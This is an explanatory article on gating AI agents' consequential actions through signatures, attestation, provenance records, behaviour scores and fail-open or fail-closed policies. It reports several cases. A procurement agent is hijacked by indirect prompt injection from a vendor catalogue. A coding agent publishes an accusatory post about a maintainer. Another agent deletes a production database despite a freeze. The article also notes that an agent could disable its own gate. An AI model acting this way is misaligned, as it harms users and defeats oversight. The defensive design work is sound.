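# Trust Signals for Gating AI Agents' Actions: Signatures, Attestation, Supply-Chain Checks and Behaviour Scores

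## What it means to gate an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, editing files, calling a payment service or sending messages. Gating an agent's actions means putting a check between the agent and its tools, so that certain actions take effect only if they pass. The check can draw on many kinds of evidence, called signals, such as cryptographic signatures on software, records of how a program was built, reports on the state of a machine, or scores of the agent's past behaviour. The idea is older than AI. Banks have long asked for a second approval for large transfers, and operating systems have checked for decades whether an account may open a file. With agents, though, a model chooses each step while it runs, based on inputs its developers never saw, and often with nobody watching.

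The gate is for consequential actions, meaning those that are hard or impossible to undo, such as releasing software to customers, paying an invoice or changing who has access to a database. An action is consequential because of the damage it would do if it were wrong, however unlikely that is. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which proposes making agents reason about rules before they act, gives the example of a procurement agent that tries to place a $45,000 order with a verified supplier. Nothing about the order looks suspicious, but the system suspends it and sends it to a manager because it is irreversible and exceeds a $10,000 threshold. The manager then approves it.

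Spending is relatively easy to gate because each payment has an amount. Publishing a post costs nothing, so there is no amount to check, and a post is very hard to take back. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents with agents, describes a software project that rejected a coding agent's proposed change because an AI wrote it. The agent then searched for information about the project's maintainer and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. According to the study, as agents become more autonomous, their users also get fewer chances to step in before an action takes effect.

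In a hypothetical example, a software company uses AI agents to release new versions of its programs to the servers that customers use. The agents make 10,000 gated requests a day, and one of them is harmful, perhaps because someone swapped the program file between build and release, or because a web page that the agent read contained an instruction to deploy something else. If a person spent two minutes on each request, reviewing them all would take about 333 hours of work a day, so software has to decide nearly all of them.

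### How a request travels

The gate has two main components. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point carries out that decision. Every request must go through the enforcement point. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) splits the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which turns it into commands to the enforcement point. Some products combine the engine and the administrator.

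For one of the deployment agents the sequence runs like this:

1. The agent's model produces a tool call, for instance "release build 4812 of the billing program to production".
2. The call arrives at the enforcement point, typically a proxy in front of the deployment tool, which holds it there.
3. The enforcement point sends the decision point a description of the request.
4. The decision point collects the signals it needs and applies the company's rules to them.
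5. The decision point sends back its answer and logs it.
6. The enforcement point forwards the call to the tool, or returns a refusal to the agent.

*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a final standard since January 2026, defines the messages in steps 3 and 5 so that an enforcement point can query a decision point without knowing how it works internally. The request can describe the subject (who is asking), the resource, the intended action and the context (Nordic APIs, *AuthZEN*). The answer is allow or deny, sometimes with extra data such as a demand for a stronger login.

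The description of an agent's action has to be concrete. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) lists the tool name, the endpoint (the address the call goes to), the arguments, the recipient and the amount, so that the record covers what the agent was about to do as well as what the user asked for. A gate can evaluate a payment much better from an amount and an account number than from "pay the supplier".

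A denial need not be final. The draft *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) lets the enforcement point submit some denied requests for approval, and each one stays denied until the decision point has evaluated it again. A gate can also quarantine an action, which keeps it from taking effect until someone has examined it. Which signals justify denial and which justify only quarantine is a separate question.

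Gating fails if an agent can bypass the enforcement point. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020; NIST SP 800-207) recommends that nothing should be able to reach a resource except through an enforcement point. If a deployment agent also holds the password to the production server, it can skip the gate, and so can anyone who takes control of it. In the classical layout, the enforcement point stands between a user and a resource such as a database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) moves it to the tool call, so that the gate can stop an agent that is allowed to read the price list from placing an order. The drawback, as *Zero Trust Architecture* warns, is that an entire organisation can stop functioning if its decision point becomes unreachable.

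### Zero trust

SP 800-207 is best known for its account of zero trust. Company networks used to be guarded mainly at the edge. A machine inside the office was trusted, and an attacker who got past the edge could move from system to system without another check. The Jericho Forum publicised this weakness in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust" for the alternative. Under zero trust, the decision point judges each request on current evidence about the requester, the device and the resource, and doesn't trust it merely because of where it comes from or because the company owns the machine.

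In Rose and colleagues' airport example, everyone who passes the security checkpoint into the boarding area is treated as trusted, and the checkpoint has no further control over them. The aim is to make the boarding area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to whatever it protects. For an agent, the trusted area is smallest when each tool call is checked separately.

The publication is less clear about how current the evidence has to be. It defines zero trust in terms of decisions per request, but one of its principles grants access per session and allows that the evaluation may have taken place only "sometime recently". That may be fine for a person reading documents, but it is too loose for an agent that commits money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company authorises its buying agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware.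 Several days into the negotiation, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit. The paper's remedy is to confirm the agent's authority again just before it commits. The same goes for any consequential action, because a check made days earlier is weak evidence that the authority is still valid.

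### The trust algorithm

Rose and colleagues call the procedure by which the policy engine grants or denies a request the trust algorithm. The name suggests a formula, but there isn't one. The publication lists the inputs, describes different ways of using them, and leaves the weights to each organisation or its supplier. There are five groups of inputs:

- the request itself, with facts about the software that makes it
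- a database of subjects, both people and programs, and their privileges
- a database of machines and their known state, which the engine compares with the state it observes
- the minimum requirements for access to the resource
- threat intelligence, meaning reports about new attacks and malicious software

Trust algorithms differ in how they use these inputs. A criteria-based algorithm grants a request only if every condition on a list holds. A score-based algorithm computes a confidence level from weighted inputs and compares it with a threshold set for that resource. If a signature is one of the criteria, an unsigned program file never reaches production, however strong the other evidence is. A score-based algorithm might let the file through if the weights allow strong results on other inputs to compensate for the missing signature. It can also use evidence that is too weak to be a required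 condition, such as an unusual time of day.

Trust algorithms also differ in whether they use history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request by itself, while a contextual one also considers the requester's recent behaviour. In the NIST example, a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day opens more than 100 in one day. Each request is within the employee's role, so a singular algorithm may well allow them all, but a contextual algorithm can raise an alert. Singular algorithms are faster and need no stored history, but Rose and colleagues prefer contextual ones where the infrastructure allows it. They add that a system is hard to use if it constantly makes people log in again for normal behaviour, and that administrators should expect an initial "tuning" phase.

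An organisation can combine the two choices freely. For the deployment agents, the four combinations might look like this (the rules are invented):

| | Singular | Contextual |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria-based | Allow if the file's signature is valid and the agent has the deployment role | As before, and only if the agent has made fewer than 50 releases today |
| Score-based | Score the request on machine state, time of day and destination | As before, and lower the score if today's releases depart from last month's pattern |

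### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Some of the signals in that table are cryptographic, and it helps to know what exactly they prove.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. For the text "abc", they begin with ba7816bf. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the decision point knows the hash of the program that the testers approved, and the file awaiting release has the same hash, the two files are for all practical purposes identical. However, an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash on record will pass the comparison.

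Key pairs deal with that weakness. A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Working out the private key from the public one is infeasible with today's computers. To sign a file m, the owner's software typically computes its hash H(m) and combines this with the private key, and the result is the signature s. To check it, the verifier runs a calculation on three things:

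Verify(public key, H(m), s) = valid or invalid

The signature is valid only if the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. An attacker who changes the file changes H(m) and cannot make a matching signature without the private key.

The verifier still has to establish whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name, say "billing build server", for a limited period. A certificate authority, which can be an outside firm or a service inside the company, signs it with its own private key. The verifier checks that signature with the authority's public key. Often the authority has a certificate from a higher authority, and the verifier follows the chain until it reaches a key it already holds and trusts, called the root. It should also check the certificate's dates and whether the authority has revoked it, because private keys sometimes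 leak.

An agent can prove its identity in the same way. The gate sends it a fresh random number, the agent's software signs the number with the agent's private key, and the gate checks the result against the agent's certificate. If the gate reused a number, an eavesdropper could record the agent's answer and send it again.

A valid signature does not show that the signed software is safe. In 2020, about 18,000 customers of the software firm SolarWinds installed updates that contained a backdoor. Darapaneni and colleagues recount that the attackers inserted it during the build, so the source code was clean and the company signed the finished update with its own certificate. A signature check would have correctly found the signature valid.

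### Why a valid identity is not enough

In an invented case from the same book, Darapaneni and colleagues show how an ordinary zero-trust policy can fail with agents. A manufacturer's procurement agent, which reads stock levels, compares quotes and places orders of up to 50,000 rupees, places forty bad orders. The policy would have authorised all of them. The agent's identity was valid, and the container it ran in (an isolated software environment, here standing in for the device) complied with the rules. Its role allowed it to read the stock system and place orders, it had clearance for the data, it was working in business hours, and nothing in its risk score stood out. But the agent had taken its instructions from a page in a vendor's catalogue instead of from the buyer. This is usually called indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows text in something it reads as though its user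 had written it.

The identity check correctly established who was asking, but the problem was where the request had come from. The book's remedy is to make the origin of the instruction part of the evidence. The software that runs the agent labels each instruction as coming from the user, the system's own settings or retrieved content, and the gate lets no consequential action proceed automatically on retrieved content. Darapaneni and colleagues say this rule alone would have stopped the first bad order, and in the story as told, it probably would have. But they concede that the same attack might have subverted the software that applies the labels. Real purchases also tend to have mixed origins. For example, the buyer asks for bolts and the catalogue supplies the part number. A spending budget for the task is cruder but needs no label. It would have cut the run of orders short without stopping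 the first.

In 2020, Rose and colleagues pointed out that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can reach. They also discussed software agents, which were then mainly tools for managing network security, and worried that an attacker could trick an agent into performing a task the attacker isn't authorized to do. An agent may also log in with weaker authentication than a person does. It might present only an API key (a fixed secret string), where an employee would need multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone).

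Microsoft describes the same gap in the documentation for Entra, its identity service. When a person logs in, Entra can check whether they completed multi-factor authentication, whether the company manages their device, and where they are. Agents usually present none of these signals, so policies designed for users can miss agents. If an organisation has no access policy that covers its agents, Entra by default grants every access token they request, and a token is the credential that opens a resource. Agents thus tend to have weaker proof of identity than employees, and even perfect proof would not have stopped the forty orders. A gate also needs evidence about the software, the machine, the particular action and the agent's behaviour.

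### False denials, false passes and the base rate

Even with more evidence, a gate can make two kinds of mistake. A false denial is a legitimate action that the gate refuses, and a false pass is a harmful action that it lets through. Security texts often call these false positives and false negatives. The false denial rate is the share of legitimate requests that the gate refuses, and the false pass rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through, so the two rates have different denominators. At the invented company, these are 9,999 legitimate requests a day and one harmful request a day.

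The base rate is the share of gated actions that are harmful, here 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure at a base rate this low, because a gate that allows every action is right 99.99% of the time even though its false pass rate is 100%.

A low base rate also means that most denials can be wrong, even when the gate is accurate. Suppose a gate catches the one harmful request each day, which is a generous assumption, and refuses only 1% of the legitimate ones. It then refuses about 100 legitimate requests a day, so only about one denial in 101 is correct. Engineers who investigate the denials will find nothing wrong in almost all of them, and may well start approving refused requests by reflex. A real company also doesn't know its base rate, because its count leaves out harmful actions that passed unnoticed.

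## Which actions to gate, and what each signal can justify

Before tuning any checks, a company can reduce mistaken denials by gating fewer actions and denying an action only when the evidence justifies it.

### Sorting the actions

Whether an action needs a gate depends on how reversible it is and, if it is wrong, how severe the harm is, how far it spreads and how fast it happens.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for deciding how much security work software may do unsupervised, treats reversibility as the most important property, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. It recounts a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite a declared freeze on changes, and a snapshot saved the data.

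Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for an exact undo. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the account that acts must be able to write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen the changed state or acted on it. They sort actions into five classes, each with a default policy:

- R0, no outside effect: act freely
- R1, restorable: act, then notify someone
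- R2, compensable, meaning that a further action reaches an acceptable state at a known cost: ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget
- R3, hard to recover, which includes every change to access rights: ask each time
- R4, irreversible, which includes disclosing information: never act without explicit authorisation

An undo command alone does not make an action restorable. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in all four test files. Merging the versions kept it, but only because the two edits did not overlap. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for agent systems, saves the earlier state before any destructive action, which makes more actions restorable, but it cannot recall a payment or an email.

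*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents' awareness of risk, distinguishes harm from reach, which are easy to confuse. In its example, leaked credentials are equally harmful in themselves whether one person receives them or a thousand, but a leak to a thousand has greater reach. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a severity scale for agents' actions, also takes into account whether an action gives another party standing access, since the harm then extends to whatever that party does later.

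Speed includes both how fast the harm spreads compared with how fast someone could stop it, and how long the action can wait. If a decision must come sooner than a competent person could review it, human approval is not a real option.

The sorting procedure follows from these properties:

1. Describe the action with its arguments, because a release to one server and a release to all of them are different actions.
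2. Establish who could undo it, how, and what the undo would leave behind.
3. Estimate the harm to one affected person or system.
4. Count the people and systems it reaches, including anything that new access rights would open.
5. Compare the two clocks.
6. Let the worst answer decide the treatment, and give unclassified actions the strictest one.

For the deployment agents, five actions might come out as follows (the ratings are invented):

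| Action | Undoing it | Harm | Reach | Speed | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | Nothing to undo, unless the log holds secrets | Small | One agent | Slow | Allow and record |
| Propose a code change | Close the proposal | Small | A few reviewers | Slow | Allow and record |
| Release to 1% of servers | Automatic return to the old version | Moderate | 1% of customers | Minutes | Gate with automatic checks |
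| Release to all servers | The old version comes back, but customer data that the new one changed may not | Large | All customers | Minutes | Gate with automatic checks, after a trial on 1% |
| Grant access rights | Removing the right does not undo what its holder did | Large | Everything the right opens | Immediate | Gate with automatic checks and a person's approval |

Published frameworks disagree about releases. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classifies production deployments, like permission changes, as irreversible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would let software deploy a patch on its own if the patch passes a fixed set of tests, goes first to a small group of servers (a canary release) and can be rolled back automatically. Much of the disagreement goes away if the description of the action includes how the software is released.

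Reading can also do harm, because an agent that has read customer records can leak them in its next message. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat outgoing calls after a read as irreversible unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded test runs and found 29 successful attacks that they could tie to a particular action. Their rule would have stopped all 29 for approval, while a rule that only distinguishes reading from writing would have stopped 18. It added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. However, stopping the other 11 attacks depends on counting a request for a web page as a possible leak.

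Classification also takes a lot of judgement. When one of the paper's authors reviewed 148 of its draft ratings with AI help, only 75 matched and 67 came out stricter. A company should expect its engineers to disagree about as much and record the reason for each rating.

### The ladder of responses

Once an action reaches the gate, there are six possible responses, in rising order of severity:

1. Allow. The action goes ahead and the gate logs it.
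2. Allow with narrower rights. In Rose and colleagues' example, the requester may read a file but not write to it. A deployment agent might get permission to release to 1% of servers when it asked for all of them.
3. Ask for approval. A person who knows the task decides whether they want this action.
4. Quarantine the action. It waits, together with its evidence, until someone has examined it for signs of tampering or error.
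5. Deny the action. The request ends, though the agent may correct the fault and submit a new one.
6. Quarantine the agent and revoke its credentials. None of its actions takes effect until an investigation clears it.

The order assumes that the action can wait. If a payment is due today, a two-day quarantine amounts to a denial.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026), which applies insurance methods to agents, describes useful substitutes for the middle steps. The system can log the proposed action without performing it, calculate what would change without changing it, or queue a draft for a signature. A reviewer who sees that a release would replace 14 files has a much easier job than one who sees only the agent's description.

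People can review only so many requests, which limits how often a gate can ask for approval in doubtful cases. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, their gate asked for approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request. To keep people from approving by reflex, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying fixed denial rules first, then fixed permission rules, and sending only the remainder to a person. If 200 of the invented company's 10,000 daily requests were to grant access rights, reviewing those at two minutes each would take under seven hours, which one or two people could manage. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* hypothesises that, at high volume, checking a sample of actions afterwards would catch more errors than approving every action. This is plausible,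 but the paper does not test it.

The sixth response needs preparation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), a set of controls from an industry association, calls for a manual kill switch that works in under a second, a circuit breaker that halts an agent automatically after repeated failures, and a way to invalidate all of the agent's sessions. Revoking a credential may achieve little if the agent's existing sessions keep working. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage, for example by leaving half the servers on the new version, so someone has to decide in advance who will finish or reverse the work.

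### Four tests of a signal

Four tests help to decide how severe a response a signal can support:

- What fact does it establish?
- Could the agent, or someone controlling it, forge or influence it?
- How fresh is it?
- How often is it wrong?

The table applies them to the main kinds of signal. Reputation here means the record of how an agent's earlier actions turned out. The last column gives the strongest response each signal can normally justify when it is the only evidence against an action.

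| Signal | Fact it establishes | Forgery or influence | Freshness | Errors | Strongest response alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | A key holder approved exactly these bytes | Hard, unless the agent can use the key or the signing service | Fixed at signing; the key may have leaked since | Rarely wrong about the bytes; expired certificates cause innocent failures | Deny the action |
| Provenance record | What the build service says it built, from what and how | Hard, unless the agent controls the build | Fixed at build time | Depends on the build service; older software often has no record | Deny the action, if policy requires a record |
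| Attestation | Which hardware and software the machine reported at one moment | Hard, if the hardware protects the key | Goes stale as soon as the machine changes | Legitimate updates can cause failures | Deny actions from that machine |
| Anomaly score | How far behaviour departs from what is expected | Easy, by imitating normal behaviour or changing slowly | Current | Most flags are false when harm is rare | Quarantine the action |
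| Reputation | How past actions turned out, as far as anyone noticed | Easy, by accumulating harmless actions | Old, and weaker after a model update | Unknown, because unnoticed harm counts as success | Narrow the rights or ask for approval |

The second test matters most for agents that both build and release software. If an agent can get a signature for any file it sends to the signing service, a valid signature proves only that the agent requested one.

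Reputation is the weakest of the five signals. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, an agent that can only recommend actions becomes eligible for more freedom after four weeks in which people accept more than 95% of its recommendations. But tired reviewers may also accept that many, so a high acceptance rate can reflect their inattention as well as the agent's quality. A poor record is still a reasonable ground for giving an agent less freedom, and little is lost if the record is unfair.

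### Failed conditions and unusual scores

Signatures, attestation and supply-chain checks can justify denying an action, but an anomaly score usually can't, because the gate needs different information to act on it.

Suppose the company allows only files signed by its build server to reach production, and a file arrives whose signature doesn't match. The gate can deny the release without anyone determining whether the cause is an attack, a mistake by the agent or disk corruption, because the file fails the rule in all three cases.

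An unusual score shows only that an action is more likely to be harmful. If the score wrongly flags 1% of the invented company's legitimate requests, a flagged action is about a hundred times more likely to be harmful than an average one, but still about 99% likely to be legitimate. Quarantine suits this uncertainty because it prevents the possible harm while someone investigates. Denial makes sense only if the action cannot wait for an investigation and wrongly allowing it would do much more damage than wrongly refusing it.

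Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, makes a similar distinction in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. He would deny any request outside an agent's role, and reduce or revoke the agent's privileges if its behaviour changes materially. Reducing privileges is defensible, but revoking them on a score alone would interrupt legitimate work about 100 times a day, based on the figures above.

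A company can turn behaviour into a condition by setting a limit. If the rule allows 50 releases a day, the gate can deny the 51st without estimating anything. This doesn't remove the uncertainty, because someone had to choose the limit, and legitimate releases can exceed it on a busy day.

Hard checks also fail for innocent reasons, such as when a certificate expires or someone replaces a key without updating the verifier. Since attacks are rare, these probably account for most failed signature checks at an ordinary company. A failed check may then be no more likely to indicate an attack than an unusual score is, so one could object that it is inconsistent to deny after a failed check but only quarantine after an unusual score.

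The company requires a signature because it cannot otherwise tell where a file came from. It still can't tell when the signature fails because someone forgot to renew a certificate, so denial is justified even if an attack is unlikely. An innocent failure can also be fixed by renewing the certificate, signing the file again and resubmitting it, while someone whose agent has an unusual behaviour score has nothing comparable to fix.

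The objection does show that a failed check supports less than it may seem to. An expired certificate is no evidence against the agent, so it can't justify revoking the agent's credentials. A file that has changed since someone signed it is more worrying, so the gate should deny the release and keep a copy of the file for investigation. The argument for denial also assumes that the condition being checked matters. If engineers override a check every week and nothing bad follows, they should either drop the requirement or find out whether they have just been lucky.

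### Failed, missing and unavailable evidence

A gate that records only "pass" and "fail" mixes up three different situations:

| State | Example | What the gate knows | Response to a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | The signature does not match the file | A required condition is unmet | Deny |
| Missing | The file came without a signature | Nobody has shown that the condition holds | Deny if the rules require a signature; otherwise decide on the other evidence |
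| Unavailable | The verifier did not answer | Nothing new about the file | Hold and retry, then follow the outage rule for that action |

*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a working draft at the body that standardises internet protocols, provides codes for a similar distinction. A verifier can report that a machine is "contraindicated", meaning explicitly untrustworthy in some respect. There is also a "warning" tier for less serious findings, which would suit the middle of the ladder. The verifier reports 0 if the evidence was insufficient and -1 if the verifier itself malfunctioned. The draft groups these two codes together because neither is a finding about the machine. A gate should still distinguish them, because 0 means the agent's operator has to supply better evidence and -1 means someone has to repair the verifier.

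A gate has to treat missing evidence as a failure wherever that evidence is required. Otherwise an attacker who couldn't forge a signature could simply remove it. Requirements can vary by environment. *Kube Policies BinauthZ*, from the payments company Block, describes a gate that verifies signatures and can also validate build records when a policy requires stronger proof of origin. A file without a build record might be allowed into a test environment but rejected from production.

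A check can be unavailable for ordinary reasons. Cisco lists software bugs, slow outside services and broken connections to the checker in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. An invalid certificate means the check failed if the certificate belongs to the file's signer, but it means the check never ran if the certificate belongs to the verifier's own connection.

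### When the verifier is down

A gate fails closed if it refuses everything during an outage and fails open if it allows everything. Kubernetes controls this with a single setting. *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise from iximiuz Labs, explains that "Fail" rejects a change if the checker doesn't respond, while "Ignore" lets it through. Cisco notes that Kubernetes defaults to "Fail". Gatekeeper, a policy checker for Kubernetes, defaults to "Ignore" and relies on a later audit to find any violations it let through, according to its *Failing Closed* page.

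A gate that fails closed, blocking actions when its checker is unavailable, can also block the checker's repair. In Gatekeeper's example, someone deletes every machine in a cluster, including those that run the checker. Restarting the checker requires a new machine, but adding a machine requires the checker's approval. The iximiuz exercise recreates a real outage of this kind, in which a cluster rejected the changes that would have restarted its checker.

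Administrators can recover by deleting the checker's configuration, which Kubernetes sensibly always permits without calling the checker. But an agent with the same permission could switch off its own gate, so only a few named people, and no agents, should have it.

Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation*, a vendor's guidance, recommends failing open (allowing requests when a check is unavailable) for checks that cover every resource in a cluster, then searching for anything that broke the rules during the outage. This works for a misconfigured program that someone can remove an hour later, but not for a payment or a leaked file, because finding it later doesn't bring it back. During an outage, the gate should therefore allow and audit actions that are easy to undo, and hold or refuse the rest.

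Failing open is riskier when an attacker can cause the outage. At the invented company, about 278 gated requests arrive during a 40-minute outage. If the outage is accidental and the gate fails open, the chance that the day's one harmful request falls within it is only about 3%. But an attacker who can cause the outage, for instance by flooding the verifier with traffic, will time the harmful request to fall within it.

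Running several copies of the verifier makes outages rarer, though Gatekeeper warns that copies on the same physical machine, network switch or power supply can fail together. Exempting critical resources from the check also helps, but listing them all is hard because some ordinary-looking settings are essential to the cluster.

For some actions refusal is itself dangerous. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in the billing program, the agents have a patch ready and the verifier is down. Each hour of refusal helps the attackers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that an accountable person define in advance what software may do in such cases and within what bounds. For the deployment agents, an emergency rule could look like this (again invented):

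1. The on-call engineer, and never the agent, declares the emergency and names the program.
2. The rule covers only patches to programs already in production, and no changes to access rights.
3. The enforcement point checks the signature itself with a stored public key, which doesn't require the central verifier.
4. The patch goes to 1% of servers first, with automatic rollback, and to the rest if the tests pass.
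5. The permission expires after two hours, and the company runs the skipped checks as soon as the verifier returns.

Without the first condition, an attacker who controls an agent could label any release urgent. The third condition keeps the most important check in force. A patch that fails this check is blocked, however urgent it is, because nobody knows what it contains.

Removing access rights can be as urgent as applying a patch, because it may be the only way to stop an attack that uses a stolen account. Granting rights is the most dangerous of the five actions in the sorting table, so the gate should treat granting and removing as separate actions. It should allow a removal during an outage, provided that the removal can't lock out the people who would have to restore the system.

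## Checking signatures and build records

The emergency rule for patches drops most checks but keeps the file signature check. That check has several parts, and skipping any of them gives attackers a way in.

### Verifying a signed artifact

A program can be a single file, but an AI model usually comes as a folder. It holds the weights (the numbers that training produced), often split across several large files, along with settings and sometimes code. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could mix validly signed files from two versions. So the publisher writes a list of every file's path and hash, called a manifest, and signs the list:

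manifest = (path 1, H(file 1)), (path 2, H(file 2)), ..., (path n, H(file n))

s = Sign(private key, manifest)

At the invented company, the deployment agents run on a model that the company downloaded. Verifying it takes five steps:

1. Hash every file in the folder and compare the results with the manifest. A changed file, a missing file and a file that isn't on the list should all fail.
2. Check the signature over the manifest with the signer's public key.
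3. Check that the signer is the one the company expects for this artifact.
4. Check that the signature appears in a public log, if the publisher uses one, and that the signer made it while the certificate was valid.
5. Compare the manifest with the files that the agent's software actually loads.

Matching files to a manifest proves nothing unless the manifest's signature is also checked, because anyone who changes a file can also write a matching manifest. Unlisted files matter because some model-loading software runs code that it finds in the folder, so an attacker could add a file of malicious code without changing any signed file.

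The check on the signer is easy to forget. A public certificate authority will issue a certificate to almost anyone, so an attacker can sign malware under their own name and pass the first two steps. The company has to record the expected signer for each artifact in advance, using a source other than the download.

A public log is a list that anyone can read and that its operator can only add to. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which the operator signs. Proving that an entry is in the log requires only the neighbouring hashes on the path to that final hash, about 30 for a log with a billion entries. Nobody vets the entries, but the log is useful because a publisher who watches it can discover signatures in its name that it never made.

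The verifier also needs a trustworthy record of when the signature was made. A signature made before its certificate expired can still be valid years later. The time has to come from the log or a timestamping service, because a thief with an expired certificate could set back the clock on their own computer.

Even after a perfect check, the files a machine loads may not be the ones that were checked. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 140-gigabyte model takes more than two minutes, so operators are tempted to verify a model once and load it many times. Anyone who can write to the folder can swap a file after the check. The company can prevent this by keeping verified files in storage that the agents cannot change, and by requesting them by hash instead of by a name such as "latest". Proving which files a machine loaded requires evidence from the machine itself.

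An old version with a known flaw also passes all five steps, because its signature is still valid. The gate therefore needs a minimum version for each program or a list of withdrawn versions.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

A publisher can keep one signing key for years. This is simple, and a verifier needs only the stored public key. But a thief who copies the private key can sign anything until somebody notices the theft and revokes the key, and replacing keys is error-prone. The attackers who compromised the security scanner Trivy in March 2026 used credentials that were still valid after an incomplete replacement, according to the security company NopalCyber (2026).

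Publishing tokens, the secret strings that let an account upload new versions, have the same weakness. Anyone who finds a working token can publish in the developer's name. *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (Barbero, 2025) describes how developers accidentally exposed such tokens in public code repositories, including some for accounts on Open VSX, the Eclipse Foundation's marketplace for code editor extensions.

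Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login:

1. The signing software creates a new key pair in memory.
2. The signer logs in to an existing account. An automated build presents an identity token instead, in which the build platform names the repository and the workflow (the script of build steps).
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
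4. The software signs the manifest and enters the signature in Sigstore's public log, Rekor.
5. The software discards the private key.

No signing key remains for an attacker to steal later. The verifier checks for an identity, such as "the release workflow of the billing repository, as vouched for by our build platform", rather than a particular key. However, anyone who controls the login can sign, and an attacker already inside the build can use the key during the short time it exists.

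The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a model-signing specification that works with both approaches. A single signature file covers the manifest of the whole model, and the publisher can make it with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore. NVIDIA has applied the specification to all of its own models in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025). It signs each version with a private key and publishes the signature beside the model, and customers verify the signature with a public certificate. NVIDIA claims to be the first major model hub to do this.

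NVIDIA also says customers can use the certificates to enforce "provenance checks". The term overstates what the certificates cover, because they identify who published a model but not which data or earlier model went into it. If someone had added poisoned examples to the training data, the finished model would still pass verification.

### Provenance records

To find out how an artifact came about, the gate needs a provenance record. For build 4812 of the billing program, the main contents might be (all invented):

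| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Artifact | billing-4812, with its SHA-256 hash |
| Source | the billing repository, with the hash of the exact code version |
| Builder | the company's hosted build service |
| Workflow | the release workflow on the main branch |
| Parameters | optimised build, production settings |

The hash ties the record to one file, so an attacker can't attach a good record to a bad program.

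in-toto, an open framework, supplies a common format for such records. Each statement names an artifact by its hash, gives the type of statement, and then has contents that depend on the type, so test results and code reviews fit the same format as provenance. Supply-chain specifications call all of these attestations, which invites confusion with reports on the state of a machine. in-toto also lets a project sign a plan of its steps and of who may perform each one. A verifier can then detect that someone skipped the tests, or that the file which came out of testing isn't the one that went into packaging.

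SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF specification, grades how far a verifier can rely on a provenance record. Its build levels work like this:

| Level | Requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A provenance record exists | Anyone who handles the record can falsify it |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform produces and signs the record | Code inside one build can interfere with another or reach the signing credentials |
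| Build L3 | The platform isolates builds and keeps signing credentials out of their reach | The platform can faithfully build malicious source code |

In its analysis of a May 2026 attack, SLSA (2026) explains that the upper two levels differ in whom the verifier has to trust. At L2 it must trust every developer who can influence the build, while at L3 it trusts the platform. A coding agent that can edit the build script is one of those developers, so if an attacker takes control of it, an L2 record of its work is weak evidence. L3 doesn't remove the problem, because projects on GitHub currently reach it by calling a shared workflow that they don't write themselves, and they then depend on whoever controls that workflow.

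L3 doesn't ensure that the source code is harmless. Version 1.2 of the specification adds a source track, which records whether a change went through the required review and who was involved. For a company whose agents write much of the code, that record may be more useful than the build record, as long as the reviewer isn't another agent under the same control.

### Matching source, builder and signer

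A provenance record helps only if somebody has decided what it should contain. The rule for the billing program might be to admit a file to production only if its source is the main branch of the billing repository, its builder is the company's build service running the release workflow, and its signer is that service.

If an engineer builds the program on a laptop from the correct source, the builder check fails. If the build service compiles an experimental branch, the builder and signer match but the source doesn't. A record typed by hand that lists the right source and builder fails the signer check. Checking only one of the three would let at least one of these files through.

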